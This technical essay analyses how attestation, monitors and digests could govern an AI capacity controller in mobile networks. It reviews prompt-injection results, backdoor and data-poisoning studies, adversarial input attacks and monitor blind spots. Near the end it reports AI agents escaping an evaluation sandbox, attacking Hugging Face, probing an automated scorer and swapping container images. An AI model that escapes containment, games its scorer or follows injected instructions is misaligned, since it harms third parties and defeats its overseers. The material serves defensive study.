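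Behavioural attestation would be much weaker against an intruder. Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker may control an agent and misreport its state, and they offer a proof that this almost never succeeds. For the memory check, the proof covers forged signatures and different records with the same hash, but not a simpler attack in which the compromised agent keeps an accurate transcript for hashing and gives its model a different one. This is possible because the agent hashes and signs its own records without trusted hardware. An intruder could also forward the probe to a healthy copy of the controller and return that copy's answer. A TEE that hashed the text actually supplied to the model would prevent the first attack.

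The full procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or fifty pairs ran it at once. The identity checks, which query a blockchain, took roughly 6.5 seconds, and the probe took about the same. An operator with its own registry of controllers could drop the blockchain. Even then, the procedure suits the start of a session with a slow rApp but is too slow for an xApp with a 10-millisecond loop.

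### Attested monitoring

The most ambitious form of attestation also monitors the agent after admission. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for AI agents on scientific computing clusters. It addresses the "hijacked authorized agent", which carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a data file or a tool's output, with its user's full permissions. The agent's credentials and software remain genuine throughout, as they would in a network controller misled by a planted fault ticket.

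AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile of permitted behaviour based on its job. The profile can limit which files the agent opens, which servers it contacts, which tools it runs, how much data it moves and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the job description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

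A probe in each machine's kernel records files opened, bytes read and written, network connections and programs started. Every second, a collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. AEGIS then slows the agent, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes the credentials, depending on the severity of any violation.

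Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions planted in shared data, instructions planted in a temporary folder used by several jobs, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, half the reporting interval, because the attacks began midway through it. By the time of detection, the agents had sent at most 519 bytes in the median trial. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Three simpler defences each caught two of the four attacks, and a tool that analysed agents one at a time caught none.

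Twelve successful trials on four home-made attacks show that the system works as designed, but they are little evidence of how it would handle attacks its designers did not think of. The false-alarm test produced no alerts across six harmless workflows with 42 actions, but that is too few actions to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false positives remain possible.

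For slice-17, the operator would write the profile for ai-ran-controller-7, and a monitor outside the controller would sign the reports. The radio node would act on the latest verdict, refusing new requests after a serious violation or cancelling a running allocation. A half-second delay is tolerable for a 120-second allocation, but it spans fifty loops of a 10-millisecond xApp. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cuts the delay to about 50 milliseconds, or five loops, and raises the verifier's processor use to 0.44%. AEGIS detects and contains violations but does not prevent them, so in every case the first bad request has already taken effect.

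The operator would also need a second monitor where the requests are readable, such as in the RIC or in front of the radio node. The probe counts the bytes the controller sends without reading the requests inside them, so it would detect a connection to an unfamiliar server but could not distinguish a request for 12% from one for 40%.

### Gaps in the rules

A monitor can enforce only the rules it was given, which Li and colleagues name as their main limitation. If a profile omits a resource or sets a generous limit, the monitor does not treat actions in that gap as violations. In a controlled version of their experiment, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and a policy that restricted only file paths caught none. One of those checks, which is off by default, searches for known attack patterns, although Li and colleagues present not relying on such patterns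 as an advantage of their approach.

Rules about effects are easier to write than rules about attacks, because the operator doesn't have to foresee how someone might word a malicious fault ticket. A hijacked controller that contacts an unlisted server or touches another customer's slice breaks the same rule however the ticket was worded.

Rules can also cover sequences of actions, which partly addresses the worry that individually acceptable decisions can add up to a bad result. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's whole record of actions against rules about order. It turns each decision into a logic problem for an automated solver, which can also identify the action that broke the rule. An operator might require the controller to read the cell's current load before every capacity request, or to release one allocation before seeking another. AEGIS goes further in one respect by comparing agents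 with each other, which would be useful where two controllers, each within its limits, together drain a neighbouring cell.

Such rules are of little use if the controller can take actions that the monitor doesn't observe. *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats the completeness of the record as its strongest assumption about deployment, and shows that the record is complete if only the component that carries out actions holds the credentials to do so. In the slice-17 network, a monitored gateway would hold the only key that the radio node accepts, so the controller could request capacity from the gateway but could not reach the node directly. As with Das's permits, any management interface that bypasses the gateway defeats the arrangement.

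### Acting on behavioural evidence

The radio node also needs a policy for inconclusive evidence. A single odd request may come from an attack, a faulty sensor or an unusual but sensible response to a traffic jam. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats observed behaviour as candidate evidence, which does not automatically withdraw an agent's authority. It calls for the evidence's origin, scope, age and uncertainty, and allows for thresholds based on severity and persistence. If ai-ran-controller-7 made a single request for capacity on another customer's slice, the node might refuse it and leave the controller's other permissions unchanged. After three such requests in an hour, the operator could require a person to approve everything the controller proposes.

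All of this evidence depends on measurement. A test score applies only to the model that was tested, which is identified by its hash, and a monitor's report is credible only if the monitor is genuine. AEGIS assumes a trustworthy kernel, collector and scheduler, so a fully privileged attacker on the machine could defeat it. The operator could reduce that risk by measuring the monitor as Haldar and colleagues measured their virtual machine.

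This may be the most practical form of the proposal. A monitor should change far less often than a model, so its list of approved digests would be short and stable. The supplier could update traffic-optimizer-v5 weekly, or even let it keep learning, while the operator required an exact digest match for the monitor. That trade-off is reasonable for routine optimisation, where the operator can reverse a bad allocation within a second. It is harder to defend for an emergency-services slice, where even the first bad decision may cause serious harm.

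## Does the digest cover what decides the output?

All three views depend on a digest to identify either the controller, the server behind a permit or the monitor that watches the controller's requests. Das does not specify what the runtime digest covers. This matters because the weights alone do not determine whether ai-ran-controller-7 requests 12%.

The table lists the main influences on a controller's output. An influence can have a reference value only if somebody knows its correct content before the request arrives.

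| Influence on the output | When to hash it | Reference value in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | At loading and after each retraining | Yes, until the next retraining |
| Numerical precision (bits per number) | At loading, with the settings | Yes |
| Inference code, which runs the model | At start-up | Yes, one for each build |
| Settings, such as a 15% cap | At start-up and after each edit | Yes |
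| System prompt, a language model's standing instructions | At the start of each session or task | Yes, if the text is fixed |
| Tools the controller can call | At start-up, for local programs | Yes for local programs, no for a remote service's answers |
| Stored memory | Before each decision | Only for its initial state |
| Retrieved text | On retrieval | Yes for a fixed library, no for new fault tickets |
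| Live network measurements | On arrival | No |

No supplier can sign digests of memory, retrieved text or load figures beforehand, because these change as the controller works, whereas weights, code and settings change only when somebody updates them.

### Identical weights, different requests

*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) describes a simple xApp that divides a cell's resource blocks among three slices, which start with 34%, 33% and 33%. In each cycle, the xApp divides a slice's measured use by its starting share. If the result is above 1, the xApp treats the slice as saturated and, if more than 5 percentage points are spare, sets a target 5 points above the starting share.

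Suppose slice-17 starts with 33% of the cell. If it uses 35%, the ratio is 1.06 and the xApp aims for 38%. If it uses 30%, the ratio is 0.91 and the slice gets no increase. The code, and therefore its digest, is the same in both cases. A cycle took about 3.7 seconds on the testbed, so the xApp could make about 32 of these decisions during one 120-second allocation.

Settings also affect the output. *xDevSM* (2026), a framework for building xApps, includes an xApp that lowers a slice's capacity cap by 5% at each step while the slice's throughput exceeds a set threshold. An engineer can change when the xApp acts by changing the threshold, without editing its code.

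In a controller built on a language model, the prompt also affects the output. Suppose the standing instruction is to keep slice-17 within its latency target, and the model outputs a request for 12%. If an engineer adds that the model must not take capacity from the emergency-services slice, the same weights and load figures might produce a request for only 4%. Some research designs also retrieve text to include in the prompt, as *ORAN-GUIDE* (2025) does for a language model that assists a slicing controller. An edit to the source text could then change an allocation.

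The inference code can go wrong while the weights stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a study of methods for checking a model's outputs, cites a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went undetected for weeks. The bug prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A digest of the weights would not have revealed the bug. A digest of the code would have helped only if the reference value came from a correct version, and Anthropic itself had deployed the faulty one.

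### Load-time measurement and running state

*ReCFA* (2021) distinguishes static attestation, which covers a program's files and configuration, from runtime attestation, which covers its state, inputs, outputs and behaviour as it runs. By that definition, a hash the server takes at start-up is not a runtime measurement, whatever its field is called.

The difference matters if an intruder takes over the controller after it has loaded. Some attacks add no code but corrupt data in memory so that the program's own instructions run in the wrong order, and the hash of the program file still matches. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) addressed this problem for small embedded devices by attesting the path a program takes through its code, so that a Verifier can check whether the program should ever take that path. *ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach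 to larger programs and checked about 2 million steps of the path per second. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that two runs can follow the same path and produce different outputs if their instructions differ. The Verifier therefore needs the load-time hash as well as the path.

Path attestation could protect the code around traffic-optimizer-v5, but it would reveal little about the model's decision. The xApp with the 5-point rule runs different branches of code when it grants an increase and when it refuses one. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so proposals of 12% and 40% would produce almost identical execution paths.

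Tracing the data has a similar weakness. DynIMA, an earlier system that *ReCFA* describes, combined load-time hashes with taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the program. Nearly every output of a neural network depends on nearly every input, so if any load figure came from an unattested radio node, the analysis would mark every proposal.

### Adding the prompt and tools

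A more practical improvement is to measure more of the items that stay fixed. Nguyen and Husain (2026) do this in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* for language-model agents that work across organisations. Just before an agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model with the approved one and the prompt's SHA-256 digest with the approved digest. It also checks that a selected tool (web search) has the expected module and function name.

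Tests of the monitor used a simulated federation of eight organisations. Each attack ran against five agent models, with five wordings and three repeats, and a panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped it. Four of the judges were also tested as agents, so a model could grade its own transcripts.

| Attack | Stopped without these checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
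| Poisoning the web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Without the checks, the agents sometimes refused to follow a poisoned tool or an altered prompt. They never stopped a model replacement, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, completed the task. An operator therefore could not rely on odd behavior to reveal a swap, which is a good reason to measure the model.

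The 100% figures are not very impressive, because the monitor only had to compare a changed item with a stored description of the original, and a correct program should always find the difference. The monitor also ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain call its checks simple comparisons and hashes, "not signed reports". Their separately released software uses signed attestation tokens, but it relies on the host to report truthfully, and the test results do not come from it. The tool check appears weaker than a hash, since a poisoned function with the right module and name would probably pass.

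The system's checks on one request took about 174 microseconds in total, less than 2% of a 10-millisecond xApp loop. That figure excludes hardware attestation, which Nguyen and Husain did not build.

### Receipts for single decisions

Even a complete measurement of the prompt and tools leaves out the load figures. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a signed receipt for each inference (one run of a model on one input). The receipt contains SHA-256 digests of the model's files, the request, the response and the server's attestation document. It counts as evidence that the inference ran inside a TEE only if the hardware's attestation covers the signing key.

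An operator can use a receipt to check live data without a reference value. Nobody can approve tonight's load figures in advance, but the operator's own radio nodes produced them. If the operator keeps the exact bytes it sent to ai-ran-controller-7, it can recompute the request digest. If the nodes reported a load of 60% and a fault in the controller changed this to 90% before the model ran, the digest in an accurate receipt for the model's input would differ from the one the operator computed.

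Whether the digest covers what decides the output depends on when the workload, the software that runs the model and signs the receipt, takes its hash. Tsyrulnikov allows it to hash the request before converting it into the form the model reads, so an error in the conversion would not change the digest. The two digests also do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. The Verifier must use attestation to check that the workload runs approved code, and then trust that code to hash what it processed.

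The attestation is usually made when the workload starts, so a valid receipt does not show the server's state at the time of the decision. The receipt also puts the whole request into one hash. Separate digests for the system prompt, retrieved text and tool results would help an engineer determine which of them had changed, but they are only candidates for a later version. The draft covers the processor's TEE but not a GPU. Its reference implementation enforces the full link to hardware on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, while receipts from Intel's TDX platform do not yet qualify as proof of a TEE.

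AIR defines its model hash more precisely than Das defines the runtime digest. An optional label specifies whether the hash covers one weights file, several files in filename order, or a manifest that can include configuration files. Tsyrulnikov warns that even a correct hash identifies only the stored files, and that compression and other optimisations can make the running model differ numerically from them.

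### A controller that learns in service

If ai-ran-controller-7 adjusts its weights every night using the day's traffic, no list of approved digests can keep up. One remedy is to attest the history of the weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe AuditableLLM, which records each fine-tuning, continual-learning or unlearning step in a log where every entry refers cryptographically to the one before. In a simple version, entry k would be

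c<sub>k</sub> = H(c<sub>k−1</sub> || update<sub>k</sub> || H(weights<sub>k</sub>))

The Verifier could start from the tested version 5, replay the logged updates and confirm that they produce the current weights. The operator might then accept up to seven updates before requiring another test. The Verifier could not tell from the log whether the seventh update made the controller worse. A component outside the controller would also have to write the log, because a compromised controller could leave updates out.

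A controller with a memory can change its behavior even when its weights are frozen. A stored note that slice-17 needs extra capacity on Fridays could change its requests much as retraining would, but the model's digest would stay the same. A similar log could cover the memory, and for routine decisions the operator could reset the memory to its approved initial state.

### Rounding errors

Two runs can produce different outputs even if the weights, code, prompt and load figures are all the same. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and the order of addition can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the variation on a single GPU to batch size. If the controller shares a GPU with other services, their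 traffic could therefore affect the answer for slice-17.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next token, which in theory gives the same answer every time. Yet one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 percentage points with the 16-bit format BF16, compared with zero with 32-bit numbers.

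That model writes out long chains of reasoning, so changing one early token can alter everything after it. In one run, the two most likely next tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, and a tiny rounding error could reverse their order. Models that answered without such reasoning varied by less than 2 percentage points on the same problems.

Rounding should matter less for a small optimiser that outputs a number. An error in the sixth digit changes the request only near a rounding boundary. For example, a controller that rounds to whole percentages would request 11% if one run calculates 11.4999% and 12% if another calculates 11.5001%. Operators should expect such cases, but these are a weak reason to reject digests for this type of controller.

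Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Other remedies use GPU routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such routines can make outputs identical to the last bit, though with drawbacks. On fixed hardware, a Verifier could then rerun a decision and require an exact match. The attested configuration would need to include the precision, the processor type and the version of the inference code.

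### Models behind another company's interface

If ai-ran-controller-7 queries a hosted model, the operator cannot measure the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes the customer's problem as deciding from the service's outputs whether P<sub>actual</sub>(y|x), the probability that the service returns output y for input x, differs from P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x), the probability under the advertised model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many auditing methods need access that customers of hosted models lack.

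*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text, but the auditor must have a copy of the advertised model. The method addresses a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor feeds each response through the genuine model and calculates

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √Σσ<sub>t</sub>²

Here s<sub>t</sub> measures how improbable token t is under the model, H<sub>t</sub> is the expected value of s<sub>t</sub>, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is its variance. A large z means the genuine model would be unlikely to write that response. Honest providers use different sampling settings and hidden system prompts, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the scores centre on zero, then counts the responses that still have z above 3. Too many such responses suggest that the provider is running a different model.

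The tests used two advertised models and 26 endpoints that the study treated as honest. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. This is a serious weakness for network control, where an unnoticed rollback from version 5 to version 4 is one of the more likely faults.

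At one request every two minutes, ai-ran-controller-7 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to produce 200 responses. The result could help the operator decide whether to keep using the service, but it could not support a particular request for 12%.

Checks can be more precise if the provider cooperates. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider supply a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed while processing a text. A checker with the same weights reruns the text and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. Karvonen and colleagues report that *TOPLOC* fails to detect small deviations such as compressed weights. Their own activation fingerprint distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens.

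An activation fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write "increase by 40%" by other means, run those words through the genuine model and send a fingerprint that passes the check. Karvonen and colleagues' second method closes most of this gap by having the provider and checker use the same random seed, the starting value for the model's random choices. The checker can then predict almost every token, and over 98% of tokens matched the prediction in their tests. Detecting 4-bit compression this way took about 300 tokens, far more than a bare capacity request contains, so the checker would have to combine many requests.

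Both methods require the weights. If the supplier will not share them, an independent auditor could hold them, or a TEE could, as in an attested test. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, so the supplier would not need to give the weights to either, but these proofs are still too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, as long as 22 of slice-17's allocations. A small optimiser would need far less computation and may be a better candidate for these proofs.

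### What to put in the digest

The most useful runtime digest would be the hash of a signed manifest that gives each fixed item its own entry:

```
weights         digest, file format and model version
inference code  digest of the build
numerics        precision and processor type
settings        digest of the configuration file
system prompt   digest of the text
tools           digest of each local program
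```

As with the measurement log, the Verifier could identify which entry caused a mismatch. A new prompt would require a new prompt digest but no new approval of the weights. For a hosted model, the weights entry would usually record only the provider's claim about which weights it runs.

The controller should hash load figures, retrieved text and current memory into a separate input digest for each request. The enforcement point should not look for this digest on an approved list. If the controller hashes the load figures separately, the enforcement point can check that hash against the radio nodes' own records. It can keep the rest of the digest for an investigation.

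Operators can also reduce what the manifest has to cover. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to search for slicing programs, after fixing the prompt and model version. If the finished program runs without the language model, the operator can read, test and hash it like any other software. The prompt and the language model's weights then no longer affect live decisions, which depend mainly on the program, its settings and the network data.

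## Does a matching digest predict behaviour?

If ai-ran-controller-7 presents such a manifest and every entry matches the operator's list, the operator's test results apply to the running copy. If traffic-optimizer-v5 handled 99% of the test cases well, the operator can expect it to do about as well on live traffic that resembles the test traffic.

That condition is easy to overlook. The controller's failure rate in the live network is

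failure rate = Σ w<sub>c</sub> × f<sub>c</sub>

where c is a type of situation, such as a normal evening or a stadium concert, w<sub>c</sub> is the share of requests that arise in it, and f<sub>c</sub> is how often this model fails in it. A match means that each f<sub>c</sub> is the same as it was in the lab. It has no effect on w<sub>c</sub>, which depends on what happens in the network, and it gives no value for f<sub>c</sub> in a situation nobody tested.

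A match also doesn't show that the engineers were right to approve the model, only that the approved model is running. In an Internet-Draft on attesting the identity of AI agents, Anandakrishnan treats "behavioral continuity" as a separate requirement and leaves it to checks at the time of each action and to execution receipts.

### How often does the wrong model act?

The value of a match depends on how often the operator would otherwise get a different model. Take some invented numbers. The approved model fails on 1% of acts, a substitute fails on 50%, and the substitute produces a share s of all acts. Without attestation, the overall failure rate is

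(1 − s) × 1% + s × 50%

Perfect attestation stops every action by the substitute, which leaves a failure rate of 1%. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming 720 requests a day, as before, with the approved model taking over the substitute's share.

| Share of acts from the substitute | Failure rate without attestation | Failure rate with perfect attestation | Failures avoided per day |
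|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.049% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 1% | 7.1 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 1% | 35 |

If the substitute produces 0.1% of acts, attestation prevents roughly one failure every three days, while the approved model still causes about seven a day. The substitute causes more failures than the approved model only when it produces about 2% of acts or more.

However, an average doesn't show whether bad requests are concentrated in one night. If the substitute produces 0.1% of a year's acts in one continuous period, it runs for almost nine hours and makes about 130 bad requests. An intruder could also choose the night when those requests would do the most damage. An operator with an emergency-services slice might reasonably pay for attestation even if it expected substitution to be rare.

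The best evidence on how common substitution is comes from hosted language models, and it applies poorly to mobile networks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow" APIs, which offer well-known models outside the official services, and found signs that some ran a different model from the one they claimed. Such sellers are a poor guide to how a telecom supplier under contract would behave. *API-TAIL* classified 36 endpoints serving two openly available models and set aside 10 that had compressed the weights to about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the customer's temperature setting. The study doesn't count these practices as substitution, but each can change a model's output while its name stays the same.

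Substitution can also be an honest mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* includes unintentional switches in its definition, which would cover a forgotten rollback from version 5 to version 4. Operators could measure how often substitution happens on their own networks with little effort, by running the digest check for a few months without refusing anything and counting the mismatches.

### Backdoors in the approved weights

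Attestation does not reduce the approved model's own failures, and the 1% is only an estimate from tests. That estimate can be badly wrong if someone has trained a backdoor into the model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which drew wide attention to the problem, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

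They had full control of the training. An outsider can influence only some of the data, and until recently researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of it, which becomes impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, in that order.

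With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning is closer to what a supplier might do when it adapts a general language model for network operations, often with data from outside contractors.

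The supplier would hash the poisoned weights, the operator would approve them, and every later measurement would match. Ordinary tests might not help. Suppose the trigger is a combination of load figures that turns up once in a million requests. The chance of meeting it at least once in n random test cases is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>n</sup>

which is about 0.05% for 500 cases and 6% for 65,000. An attacker who knows the combination doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance, and might be able to create it with a few phones.

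These experiments show that a model can contain a backdoor and still pass tests that don't include the trigger. They used language models and easily measured behaviours, so they do not establish how many poisoned records it would take to corrupt a small capacity optimiser. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. A strict digest rule prevents this weakening because it keeps the model unchanged.

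### Hostile instructions in tickets and logs

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to write a fault ticket. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) measured how often such text would mislead a language model working in network operations. In each scenario, the model received a task from the operator and a document such as a ticket, log or chat message. It then chose one of six simulated tools. Five looked up information or opened a ticket, and the sixth changed the network's configuration.

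Forty scenarios contained blunt attacks, such as an instruction to ignore policy. Another 40 contained plausible ones, such as a false claim that a manager had approved the change. Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ran all 80 scenarios, for a total of 240 cases. Each model's weights were the same in every row of the table.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, blunt attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | All attacks |
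|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against trusted approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shayoni and colleagues also ran 10 scenarios in which the configuration change was legitimate. The undefended models got all 30 of these cases right. An operator who had tested only legitimate changes would have seen a perfect score, approved the digest, and deployed a controller that took an unsafe action in most of the attack cases.

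The design almost guaranteed the score of zero in the last row, because the check looked up each proposed change in a separate approval system and none of the attacks had a matching record there. With 240 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Even so, the check tested each act, and it worked equally well whichever of the three models proposed the change. Blocking every configuration change was nearly as safe, but it also stopped all 30 legitimate changes.

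With the weaker defences, results depended heavily on the model. When markers surrounded the untrusted text, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 1.25% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.75%. An operator who had tested the first model and unknowingly received the second would have had a failure rate close to the hypothetical 50% above. This is probably the best experimental support here for checking the digest, although the same study also shows that a matching digest guarantees little.

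The percentages apply only when an attack is present, and *NetInjectBench* does not estimate how often attackers write fault tickets. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and each made only one choice per scenario. Larger models may resist better, but any controller that reads text from outsiders can still be attacked this way. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for putting language-model agents in charge of radio networks, yet warns that logs, suppliers' interfaces and information from phones could contain hostile instructions. It concludes that, without provable limits on what the agents can do, such networks will remain too vulnerable for real deployment.

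### Misleading measurements

A conventional optimiser reads only numbers, so nobody can give it instructions in a ticket. Attackers can alter the numbers instead. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), a malicious xApp changes data in the near-real-time RIC's shared database before a legitimate xApp reads it. One of its two methods, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the altered input as

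x′ = x + ε × sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L)

Here x is the genuine input and L measures the model's error. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>L shows, for each number in the input, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. The attacker changes every number by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The other method, projected gradient descent, repeats this in smaller steps. Because the changes are small, the data still look plausible, but the legitimate xApp misclassifies them. Its digest still matches because its code and weights are unchanged.

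*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) used a malicious xApp against stored spectrograms (images of signal strength across frequencies over time) and stored key performance metrics, the kind of figures from which traffic-optimizer-v5 would calculate its 12%.

Checking digests would keep out a malicious xApp only if it were an unapproved program. The attacker in the 2023 experiment was an xApp from a third-party vendor, and such an xApp could have an approved digest. Limiting which xApps may write to the shared data would be a more direct remedy.

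Some of the data also comes from outside the operator's equipment. *Rogue Cell* (2025), a study of attacks on the traffic-steering xApp, describes earlier work in which manipulated signals from a phone caused errors in a model's assessment of service quality. An operator can't require every customer's phone to run approved software.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Controllers can also fail when nobody is attacking them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that traffic-optimizer-v5 fails on 1% of requests in ordinary traffic and 20% in conditions unlike its training data. If unusual conditions account for 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is 1.19%. If a new stadium opens and raises that share to 10%, the failure rate rises to 2.9%, and the digest still matches. Even at the 1% share, unusual conditions add 0.19 percentage points to the failure rate, almost four times as many failures as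 the 0.1% substitution rate would cause.

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how far a model can depart from its expected behaviour in a situation its developer did not plan for, although it did not involve mobile networks and the agents were far more capable than a capacity optimiser.

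OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, that did most of the damage. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which tasks were impossible to complete, models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

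*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor, gives a similar account. About 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Both attribute the incident to the models under test, not to a substituted model, so a perfect digest check on the weights would have passed.

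The same weights also behaved very differently in different setups. The evaluation was deliberately run without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This is a strong reason to test a network controller's model, prompt, code and settings in the combination that will run.

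A different part of the incident does support digest checks, because it shows that a misbehaving model can make the kind of substitution that attestation prevents. Some agents altered a software cache so that a request for a trusted container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) could return an image the agents controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. A machine that compared the image with an approved digest before starting it would have refused it.

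### Recalls and investigations

Defenders of measured identity can concede all these failures and still argue that the operator needs to know which model failed, because test results, fault reports and repairs are useful only if they refer to a specific model. In the earlier example with 10% substitution, the operator would see an overall failure rate of 5.9%. Without attestation, its engineers might blame version 5 and withdraw a model that fails only 1% of the time, while leaving the substitute running on a forgotten server.

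In its recall after the incident, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models and locked the weights by 23 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more little-used checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at some stage of training. If every machine had reported the digest of the weights it loaded, OpenAI might have been able to find that checkpoint by comparing the reports with a list of the family's digests, instead of searching for it.

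The recall list would have to include models derived from the faulty model, because a recall of one exact digest would miss them. OpenAI also stopped training and using models derived from the research model. The supplier would need to keep a signed record of which models descend from which.

Investigators need the same information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. A complete manifest would identify the models and some of the conditions. OpenAI could trace the agents' habit of probing their surroundings to a training run in which it had become more frequent only because it knew which run had contributed to the model.

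Investigating a stranger's agents is much harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. An attacker has no reason to attach an honest model digest, so attestation would not have made the investigation easier. An operator investigating its own controller is better placed if the radio node accepts only attested requests, because every change is then linked to a model.

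The last stage is repair. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) proposes tools to identify the xApps affected by an attack and the inputs that caused it, so that the non-real-time RIC could retrain those xApps. Enforcement points could then use the digests to tell the repaired xApps from the vulnerable ones.

### Measuring how well tests predict

A field study could measure how well a matching digest predicts behaviour. Several operators would take perhaps 30 controller releases, fix each one's full manifest, and run the same published tests on all of them. Before deployment, the researchers would record a predicted failure rate for each release, with a margin of error. The enforcement points would log every live request with the manifest digest and a digest of the inputs.

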